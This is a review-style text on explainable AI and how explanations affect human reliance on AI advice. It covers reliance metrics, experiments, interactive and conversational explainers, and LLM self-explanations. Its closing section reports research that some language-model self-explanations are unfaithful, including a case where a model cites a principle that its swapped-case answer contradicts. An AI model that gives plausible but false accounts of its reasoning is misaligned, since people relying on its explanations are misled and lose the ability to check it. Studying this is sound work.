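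People can still misread a readable model. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, participants who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were false. But they were just as willing to deploy the model, and the data scientist who accepted the spike at age 38 was looking at a GAM.

An interpretable model's reasons also aren't necessarily unique, because a short decision tree and a table of points can refuse the same people on different grounds. The model doesn't show whether debt makes people default, or whether our applicant still owes £20,000. It would let her see exactly how the bank used that figure, but she would still need someone at the bank who could correct it.

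## Whether explanations lead to better decisions

A loan officer who sees a model's score and the reasons for it still has to decide whether to follow the score. Ideally, the officer will follow it when the reasons are good and reject it when they are bad. Researchers test this by giving people decisions with known answers, showing explanations to only some of the people, and comparing how many decisions each group gets right.

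### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of trust from research on automation, in which a person trusts an adviser if they believe it will help them reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they could come to harm. Reliance is what they do with the advice. Someone may distrust a bank's adviser but decide that following the advice is still their best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation that looks wrong. So a questionnaire about trust can't show how much people rely on a system, or whether they should.

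Appropriate reliance means following the system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often people's final answers match the AI's when it is right and differ when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues object that people would have given many of those answers anyway. In their procedure, people answer alone, then see the advice and answer again. Two ratios cover the cases in which the advice could have made a difference:

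- **Relative AI reliance.** Of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance.** Of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Someone who used the advice perfectly would score 100% on both.

Suppose a loan officer practises on 100 old loans by predicting whether each borrower repaid, and a model makes the same predictions. Both are right about 60 loans, only the model about 20, only the officer about 10, and neither about the last 10. The officer alone therefore gets 70 right, and the model alone gets 80. Assume the officer never changes an answer the model agrees with. The table compares the model's advice without an explanation to its advice with a persuasive explanation.

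| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officer switches when only the model is right | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Officer holds firm when only the officer is right | 7 of 10 (70%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Final answers that match the model's | 85 | 96 |
| Correct final answers | 60 + 12 + 7 = 79 | 60 + 18 + 2 = 80 |

With the explanation, the officer agrees with the model 11 more times but gets only one more loan right, for a total of 80. An officer who followed the model every time without reading anything would also get 80, and one who used its advice perfectly would get 90. A bank that measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that the explanation worked very well.

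Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. In the example, that would take at least 81 correct answers, so the officer falls short both times. Schemmer and colleagues say that people rely appropriately only if they reach this level, which is a stricter definition than most. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten defined appropriate reliance by the simple count, ten by the two ratios, and two by whether the AI's influence on people did good or harm. These different definitions make it hard to compare results across studies.

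Judging reliance by outcomes can also be misleading. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two loan applications with identical figures. The AI recommends lending to both, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, an officer who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and overrelied once, although nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person followed the AI when it could be expected to do better than they would. This is fairer to the officer but harder to measure, because it requires estimating how well the person and the AI would each do on each kind of case. In an experiment that assigns people to groups at random, luck affects every group about equally, so the outcome-based ratios can still show which interface works better.

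The ratios also don't measure what people do after they reject bad advice. Fok and Weld describe an AI that is right 10% of the time and two people who can always tell when it is right. Both use the advice almost perfectly, but the one who is 80% accurate alone ends up at 82%, and the one who is 50% accurate alone ends up at 55%.

### What the experiments found

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI alone had always done better in these experiments than the person and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI scored 87.0%. When an AI is that much better than its users, an explanation could raise their accuracy just by making them defer to the AI, even if they learned nothing from the explanation.

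Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Each condition had about 100 participants after screening. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions.

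On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure scored 89%, which was better than both. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference in the other two tasks either.

These averages combine effects in opposite directions. For the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the loan officer in the example. For the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make its users wary.

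The team also tried an explanation that changed with the AI's confidence. When the AI was unsure, the explanation highlighted the evidence for both answers. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, as intended, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

Schemmer and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their two ratios. They asked 200 people online to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, and showed half of them LIME explanations as highlighted words. Relative AI reliance was higher with explanations (38.9%) than without (29.6%), while relative self-reliance was only slightly lower (69.5% against 71.9%), a difference that could easily be chance. People seem to have accepted more good advice without accepting much more bad advice. But the increase in AI reliance was only just statistically significant, and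 the group with explanations got only 56.3% of answers correct, where guessing gives 50%. The two groups rated their trust almost the same, so trust ratings alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

*Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the opposite pattern among 126 people who classified images. Explanations shown with confidence scores made people better at keeping their own correct answers but worse at accepting the AI's correct ones. It seems that explanations can make people rely on the AI more or less, but neither change helps much if people can't tell which answers to accept.

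Most of this evidence comes from novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Two experiments that Valerie Chen and Ameet Talwalkar worked on come closer to real jobs. In 2022, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated an earlier study of online shopping fraud with professional analysts, after changing the set-up to resemble the analysts' actual work more closely. They came to very different conclusions from the original study, and found no evidence that any of three popular explanation methods helped. In 2023, Kim, Chen and colleagues gave 271 crowd workers a document-matching task that stood in for work such as assigning papers to reviewers. Explanations of the model made the workers less accurate, while aids designed for the task made them more accurate. The workers' opinions of how useful each aid was did not match its effect.

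*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis that found no significant difference in people's performance with and without explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and that whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks such as writing showed more gain.

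An average effect near zero could mean that some explanations help and others do harm, so it is useful to know what distinguishes them.

### Making people think first

One possible reason for the poor results is that people don't read explanations closely. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. They tested cognitive forcing functions, interface features that make people think before they accept an answer. Doctors use similar techniques, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

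The researchers analysed data from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Another group had no AI.

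| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but on the questions the AI got wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all questions rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 points on those should have raised the total by almost five points. The shortfall suggests that people using the forcing designs also rejected some good advice.

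Every participant who had the AI's help also got explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped or harmed. It does show that the same explanation has different effects depending on when people see it. People found the forcing designs more complex to use. People who trusted or liked a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a bank that let its officers vote on an interface might choose the one that leads to the most overreliance.

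Forcing designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. A bank could ask officers to record a decision before the model's score appears, but the officers who most need this step may type in anything and wait for the score.

### When people can check the answer

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a different account of why people accept bad advice. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain by getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task alone, many people will accept the advice unchecked. For example, checking an AI's calorie estimate for every ingredient in a photo of a meal can be as tedious as counting the calories oneself.

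Researchers tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 people in total. Each maze had four possible exits, but only one was reachable from the start. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time. In most conditions with an explanation, a highlighted line showed the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance, presumably because people could solve those mazes easily. It made no clear difference in 25-by-25 mazes either, although the researchers had expected one. In 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced overreliance. Checking a highlighted route for walls is much easier than finding a route through a maze that size.

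Overreliance also depended on the form of the explanation. When the AI described its route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people overrelied about as much as they did with no explanation. When the line showing the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice, though only 15 people saw this version. People overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, people valued explanations more when the maze was hard and when the explanation was easy to read.

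These are the clearest cases of explanations reducing overreliance, but the researchers designed them so that every error would be visible. A SHAP chart for a wrong credit score looks just like one for a correct score, so users can't spot the error from the chart.

Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easier to verify. To do better than either they or the AI would alone, people have to accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. They can do some of this by looking at its confidence or remembering where it has failed before. An explanation adds something only if it helps them tell whether a particular answer is right.

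Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to the solution of a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check. Feature attributions don't make an answer quick to check, because they describe how the model reached it. An AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, such as the enthusiastic first sentence of a review that later turns hostile. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer. A person who notices the bad reason may reject the right answer, or must solve the problem from scratch, which saves no time.

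In support, they list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone (complementary performance). The five include the mazes and questions whose answers people could confirm in a quoted passage. In the other 24, they judged that the explanation did not allow verification. Three of those also showed complementary performance, but people had done as well there with only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. The results without complementary performance include predicting loan defaults.

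This split is impressively clean, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. Unless researchers can judge this in advance, they could dismiss any counterexample by saying that the explanation must not have allowed verification after all. Fok and Weld do make a testable prediction about a task in which people must find the nearest of a maze's three exits. They expect that showing the shortest route to the AI's chosen exit won't help, because another exit may be closer, but that showing the shortest routes to all three will.

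The theory also implies a limit on how much any explanation can help a loan officer, because nobody can verify on the day of the application that a borrower will repay in five years' time. But the officer can verify the facts the model used. If the screen shows the date of the debt figure and a link to the current balance, the officer can see in a few seconds whether the figure is out of date.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning than whether it lets the user verify the answer. For example, a user can check that a route reaches the exit without knowing how the AI found it. Their argument holds for someone who only wants the correct answer, but not for our applicant, who needs the model's real reasons.

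### Explanations written by language models

Most of these experiments took place before people routinely used large language models, and they tested highlighted words, bar charts or short arguments by experts. A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with university students on how such explanations affect decisions.

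The first study gave 27 students visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Half the explanations were heat maps and half were text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

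The other two studies compared separate groups of 20. One used 100 students and the visual puzzles, and the other used 80 students and LSAT questions. The AI was right about six of the ten questions in both studies.

| What students saw | Visual puzzles correct | LSAT questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | – |
| AI's answer only | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and language-model explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
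| Answer and heat map | 55.0% | – |
| Answer and expert's explanation | – | 55.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students who saw the language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations did best on every measure. Students who saw them followed 89.2% of the model's right answers, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only its answers, and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 27.5%.

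In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the revised version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues conclude that no single kind of support was consistently best. On the visual puzzles, neither explanations nor probabilities significantly improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone, and the differences in recovery from the AI's errors were not significant either. The first version claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. It also claimed that, on the visual puzzles, these explanations substantially reduce people's ability to recover from the AI's errors, while showing probabilities led to significantly better results. The more cautious conclusion fits the data better, since groups of 20 are too small to rank several similar interfaces.

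The LSAT result is harder to dismiss because the gain was 24 points. One explanation is that LSAT questions are themselves about written arguments, so a student can compare the explanation with the question line by line. That would support Fok and Weld's theory. Even an argument for a wrong answer might help, if putting it into words exposes the flaw. But Bansal and colleagues also gave people written arguments for LSAT questions and found no benefit, and Fok and Weld counted those arguments as not allowing verification. Fok and Weld would have to explain what makes one argument easier to check than another.

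The comparison with probabilities was also less fair than it looks, because the language model often gave a very high probability to wrong answers on the LSAT questions, so its probabilities were poor at warning students of its mistakes. Since no group answered the LSAT questions without the AI, the study can't show whether 72.5% is better than these students would have done alone.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found that explanations affected agreement more than error detection. Natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people in one comparison corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

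The kind of information people read may matter more than whether they read any. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who more often used the AI's explanations reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. These are correlations, and those for explanations are fairly weak. Sceptical people may simply be more inclined to look at the evidence.

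Older studies found that explanations often make people agree with an AI without making them more accurate. This still holds for language models in some tasks, but it is not a general rule. The models are also changing quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 10 of 16 visual puzzles when Cohen and colleagues tested it, and people now use much stronger models. As models make fewer mistakes, accepting every answer becomes a better strategy on average, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot because a stronger model's explanations for them are probably more convincing.

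### Evidence instead of a recommendation

If people settle on the AI's answer as soon as they see it, a designer could leave the answer out. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this approach evaluative AI. He describes two imaginary friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against that option and any others you suggest.

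Most explainable AI behaves like Bluster. Even a counterfactual only shows why the AI did not choose another option, not why that option might be right. Miller argues that Prudence fits how experts make decisions. Experts use intuition to narrow the choice to a few possibilities, then look for evidence for and against each. Prudence lets people concentrate on the actual problem, such as what is causing a patient's symptoms, instead of having to work out why the AI said what it said, as they do with Bluster.

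An officer inclined to refuse our applicant would enter that option and see the evidence on both sides. Her debt might count against her, and her ten years in the same job in her favour. The officer could then do the same for a smaller loan. Miller recommends this for decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable for the result and has time to explore the options. A bank that handles thousands of small loans a day would probably find it too slow.

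When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But in practice people may prefer to be told the answer, and Buçinca and colleagues found that people's preferences are a poor guide to which interface leads to better decisions.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a working version using a measure called weight of evidence. For each feature, it compares how likely that feature would be if a hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false:

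weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | hypothesis true) / P(feature | hypothesis false) ]

If a debt of £20,000 is twice as common among borrowers who default as among those who repay, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive, so the debt is evidence for default. A negative logarithm would be evidence against default. In experiments, people who used this approach made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. However, they ignored good advice slightly more often than people who received a recommendation.

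*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that people's decisions did not improve when they were shown evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. Participants had no recommendation to copy, but they paid only superficial attention to the evidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account predicts that people will skim the evidence if weighing it takes more effort than they think the decision is worth.

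Withholding the model's answer also has a drawback when the model is more accurate than the person. In the example of 100 loans, only the model was right about 20 and only the officer was right about 10. An officer who never sees the model's predictions can't be misled by them about those 10, but has to work out the other 20 from the evidence.

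## Explanation as a two-way exchange

Most of the explanations in these experiments were fixed, so people could read or ignore them but could not reply. Abdul and colleagues wanted interactive explanations, in which the user's actions change what the system shows or how the model behaves. Sokol and Flach, whom *ReasonX* (2026) quotes, expect users to be able to "tweak, tune and personalise" an explanation until it answers their own question.

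Users can interact with an explanation in three main ways. A loan officer might choose what to see, for instance by hiding everything except the applicant's debts. The officer might ask a follow-up question, such as what the applicant's score would be if she paid off half her debts. Or the officer might correct the model by telling it to stop using postcodes. Only the correction changes the model, and it can affect every later applicant's score.

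A review of 48 user studies, *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (2023), found that interactive explanations seemed more useful to people and improved how well people and AI performed together, but took longer to use. Results conflicted on whether interaction increases mental effort or overconfidence.

### Choosing what to see

Our applicant's counterfactual was that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, which is no use to her if she can't raise her income. Only she knows which changes are possible for her. *ReasonX* lets users add and remove constraints, so she could fix her income at £30,000 and ask again. The new answer might be to cut her debt by £12,000.

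Weld and Bansal imagine a user checking a program that tells pictures of dogs from pictures of fish. LIME shows the user which parts of a picture mattered. The user suspects that the background influenced the program's answer, so they erase the background and submit the picture again to check.

Experiments with this sort of control have had modest results. In *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), operators who chose which information to open worked faster and trusted the system more. They also scored higher (55.0% against 50.6%), but that difference could easily be chance. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) found no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people agreed with wrong predictions. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), machine-learning experts could redirect an image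 classifier's attention and see its new prediction. They correctly judged whether the original prediction was right 73.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for a fixed explanation. Fok and Weld's theory would explain this, since watching a model change its answer doesn't necessarily make any of its answers easier to verify.

### Explanatory debugging

Correcting a model has produced clearer gains. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built an email program called EluciDebug that sorts messages into folders. It works in a loop:

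1. The program predicts a folder for a message and shows which words influenced the prediction, with the most influential in larger type. It also shows how the number of messages already in each folder affected the result.
2. The user adds words that the program should consider, removes irrelevant ones, or drags a bar to make a word count for more or less. The user can also simply file a message in the right folder.
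3. The program updates its model immediately and marks the predictions that changed.
4. The user keeps the edit or undoes it, and carries on.

The model is a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how common each word is in each folder:

Pr(word | folder) = (artificial count + real count) / (sum of both counts over all words)

The artificial count is normally 1, so that a word that hasn't yet appeared in a folder doesn't get a probability of zero. When the user drags a bar upwards, the program raises this count, as if the word had appeared more often. Suppose "Stanley" has appeared twice in the hockey folder and the counts for all words add up to 100. Its probability is (1 + 2)/100, or 3%. If the user raises the artificial count from 1 to 7, the probability becomes (7 + 2)/106, or about 8.5%. As more messages arrive, the program increases the artificial count in proportion, so that the user's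 edit doesn't gradually lose its effect.

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to train the program to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball. The program started with only ten labelled messages. Forty people used the full version, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only file messages. The table gives accuracy as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the program puts messages in a folder where they don't belong or misses ones that do belong there.

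| Average per person | Explanations and edits | Filing only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages filed | 47 | 182 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1, retrained on all words in the filed messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of how the program works (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People who saw explanations understood the program better and improved it with fewer actions. But when the researchers retrained both groups' classifiers on every word in the filed messages, ignoring the edits, the filing-only group's classifiers did better because that group had filed almost four times as many messages. The editing tools may even have distracted people from filing, since three of those who had them filed no messages at all. So explanatory debugging is most useful when examples are scarce or users' needs change quickly. Most people who saw explanations learned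 which words mattered, but even they averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about the effect of folder size.

Users who can change a model may make it worse, which is why Kulesza and colleagues gave their program unlimited undo. But undo helps only if the user notices the damage. A message about goalkeepers is easy to spot in the baseball folder, while a loan officer who removes a useful feature from a model may not discover the mistake until borrowers default years later. A bank would have to test each edit on past loans before adopting it.

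Email also avoids a conflict of interest, because the model serves the person who edits it. Our applicant would have a reason to tell the bank's model to ignore debt. She should be able to correct the facts about herself, but letting her rewrite the rule for everyone would make little sense.

### How a correction enters the training objective

EluciDebug's users could edit the model directly because naive Bayes is simple. In a neural network, no single weight stands for "snow" or "debt", so users have to correct the model through training. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods for this, under the name explanatory interactive learning. Typically the system picks an example for the user to label and shows its own prediction with a saliency map or a LIME explanation. The user supplies the right label and marks any inputs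 the model should not have used. If the model has classified a husky as a wolf because of the snow behind it, the user relabels the picture and marks the snow.

One method, CAIPI, turns the correction into new data. It copies the picture several times, replaces the snow with random values, keeps the label "husky", and retrains the model on the enlarged dataset. In these copies, the snow no longer helps predict the label, so the model learns to rely on it less.

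Another method, called "right for the right reasons", changes the quantity that training minimises. In simplified form, it is:

loss = prediction error + λ Σᵢ aᵢ |rᵢ|

Here rᵢ is the relevance the explanation gives to input i, and aᵢ is 1 if the user marked that input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. λ sets how much the user's marks count. Suppose one version of the model has a prediction error of 0.10 and gives the snow a relevance of 0.6, while another has an error of 0.12 and gives it 0.05. If λ is 0.1, their losses are 0.16 and 0.125, so training favours the version that mostly ignores the snow. If λ is 0.01, the losses are 0.106 and 0.1205, so training favours the version that uses it.

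If every wolf in the training data stands in snow, the data don't discourage the model from relying on snow, so the user supplies information that more pictures of the same kind would not. But the penalty for relying on snow applies to the explanation, so it is only as good as the explanation method. If the method misdescribes the model, the user may correct a fault that doesn't exist. The measured relevance of snow could also fall while the model still uses snow in a way the method doesn't detect. Testing the model on huskies in snow and wolves on grass would show whether the correction worked.

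Teso and colleagues add that marking pixels takes more effort than supplying a label, that people make mistakes in their corrections, and that many studies simulate users instead of recruiting them. Marked pixels can also be ambiguous, since marking a red sports car doesn't show whether the problem is the colour or the car. Some researchers therefore let users state corrections in terms of concepts.

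### How a conversational explainer works

Choosing and correcting both require users to know what an interface offers. A conversational explainer lets them ask in their own words.

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built such a system for models that use tables of data. If a loan officer asked what would happen if our applicant earned £10,000 more, TalkToModel would answer in three steps:

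1. **Parse the question.** A language model translates it into a short program: select this applicant, add 10,000 to income, predict. The software blocks any output that would break the grammar of the programming language.
2. **Run the program.** The software changes the figure and queries the bank's model. If the officer asks for reasons instead, it computes several versions of LIME and one of SHAP. It then slightly disturbs the features that each explanation ranks highest, and chooses the explanation whose top features change the prediction most.
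3. **Phrase the result.** The software puts the numbers into a sentence that the developers wrote in advance, so the language model has no chance to invent them.

The system also keeps track of earlier questions, so if the officer then asks "And for people over 30?", it repeats the last operation on that group. Slack and colleagues found that their language could express 30 of the 31 questions they took from the question bank by Liao, Gruen and Miller. They left out social questions, such as what happened when other people used the system.

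Parsing was the weak point. The best language model produced exactly the right program for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset, but for only 24% to 51% when the question combined operations in a new way. After a wrong parse, the system can give an accurate answer to a different question from the one the user asked. TalkToModel reduces this risk by restating the question in its answer, for example "on data with age greater than 30", so that an attentive user can catch the mistake.

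To test the whole system, Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without machine-learning experience, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each person used TalkToModel to answer five questions about a diabetes model and a popular point-and-click dashboard to answer five similar ones. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction.

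| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: answers correct | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question, everyone | 159 seconds | 76 seconds |

A conversation can save time, at least compared with searching through a dashboard's tabs. About 73% of the healthcare workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel, but only 54% of the professionals did, even though they answered every question correctly with it. One professional preferred to look at the data and reach a conclusion without it.

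These questions had answers that people could look up, and the researchers told participants what to ask. The study therefore shows that conversation makes facts about a model easier to find, but not whether a doctor would ask the right question without help or know what to conclude from the answer.

### When the question rests on a misreading

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi studied what people conclude when an explanation lacks the information they want. They showed nine people without machine-learning training three explanations of a credit-card limit decision: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed.

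People read the stated information correctly but made unsupported inferences about the rest. Four assumed that if a feature had lowered the score, its SHAP value showed which way to change it. Seven took the features in the counterfactual to be the most important ones. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because people need to know the details an explanation hides to tell what it can't show.

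Giving people more information did not reliably help. When the nine participants saw all three explanations on one dashboard, some used the extra ones to confirm their mistakes. The participants then tried a chatbot that, like TalkToModel, answers each question with a suitable explanation. Many still misread the original explanation, because the chatbot never pointed out their errors.

Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that does point this out. A language model identifies what the user wants to know and compares it with written notes on what the current explanation can and cannot show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why, then provides one that can. Suppose our applicant asks how much her score would rise if she halved her debt. The chatbot would explain that her SHAP value of −0.25 compares her with other applicants, then show her the curve for debt.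 As in TalkToModel, ordinary software computes the figures.

In an online experiment, 316 people studied either SHAP values or curves for two applicants. One group had only the explanation, a second also had a chatbot that explained what the explanation could not show, and a third had the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without any chatbot. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

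| | SHAP values | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Navigator users also did better on the four questions that the explanation did answer, by about 13 percentage points. If hearing the chatbot describe the explanation's limits had only made them choose "cannot tell" more readily, they should have done worse on these questions. The experiment had no group with an ordinary question-answering chatbot, so it can't show how much of the gain came from seeing a second explanation.

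Even with the full Navigator, people missed more than a third of the questions that had no answer. They also spent an average of 7.4 minutes talking to it about two applicants. A loan officer couldn't do that for every case, but might not need to, because the benefit carried over to new applicants. Participants took the test straight afterwards, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. In the two groups that had a chatbot, 77.5% of participants' questions were about something the explanation could not show, which suggests that misreadings of this kind are also common outside test questions. But participants had to ask at least five questions about each applicant, whereas a real applicant who is sure she understands her refusal may not ask any.

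### The case for studying explanations as dialogue

In all these experiments, researchers measured what people knew or decided at the end. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that researchers should also study the conversation itself, including its timing and tone, and how the system responds when someone is confused. They illustrate this with scenarios adapted from earlier studies. In one, a health app advises Margaret, who is 72, to raise a concern with her doctor. When she asks what caused it, the app gives her average blood pressure and a "medication adherence score" of 61%. The figures are accurate, but she finds them confusing and never mentions them to the doctor. In another, an AI tutor gives a student the same correct explanation of an algebra problem three times without noticing that she has misunderstood which term to deal with first.

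Suchman's photocopier also failed to detect misunderstandings. Showing people Margaret's explanation once and asking them to rate its accuracy would not reveal the problem. Mathur and Desai offer no data, and their proposals are mostly open questions, such as whether a warm manner makes people less willing to challenge an explanation. That question matters because a system that adapts well to its listener may also become better at persuading them.

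Their last scenario shows how this could happen. David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he had mentioned travelling with a child and liking the outdoors, so it gave priority to family-friendly parks. He is satisfied, but can't tell whether those preferences affected the recommendation or whether the assistant put the reason together afterwards.

### Language models that explain themselves

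TalkToModel and Explanation Navigator use a language model to discuss a separate model and compute the reasons with other software. When a language model makes the decision itself, people can ask it why, and its reply is called a self-explanation. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. A model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates its answer, and they argue that it has no access to a record of how it produced that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

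Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a way to measure how much these explanations reveal. If an explanation is faithful, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do in similar cases. They tested this as follows:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient described in a short profile has heart disease, and explains its answer.
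2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and answer, and predicts how the first model will answer for a real patient who differs in one or two features.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction again with the explanation in view.
4. The researchers check both predictions against the first model's actual answer.

They then calculate what share of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

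gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 77% with them, the gain is 7 points out of a possible 30, or 23%.

The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model that wrote them and are not just plausible stories, which any capable model could write.

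But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and steering it into four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to steer into the men, which contradicts that principle.

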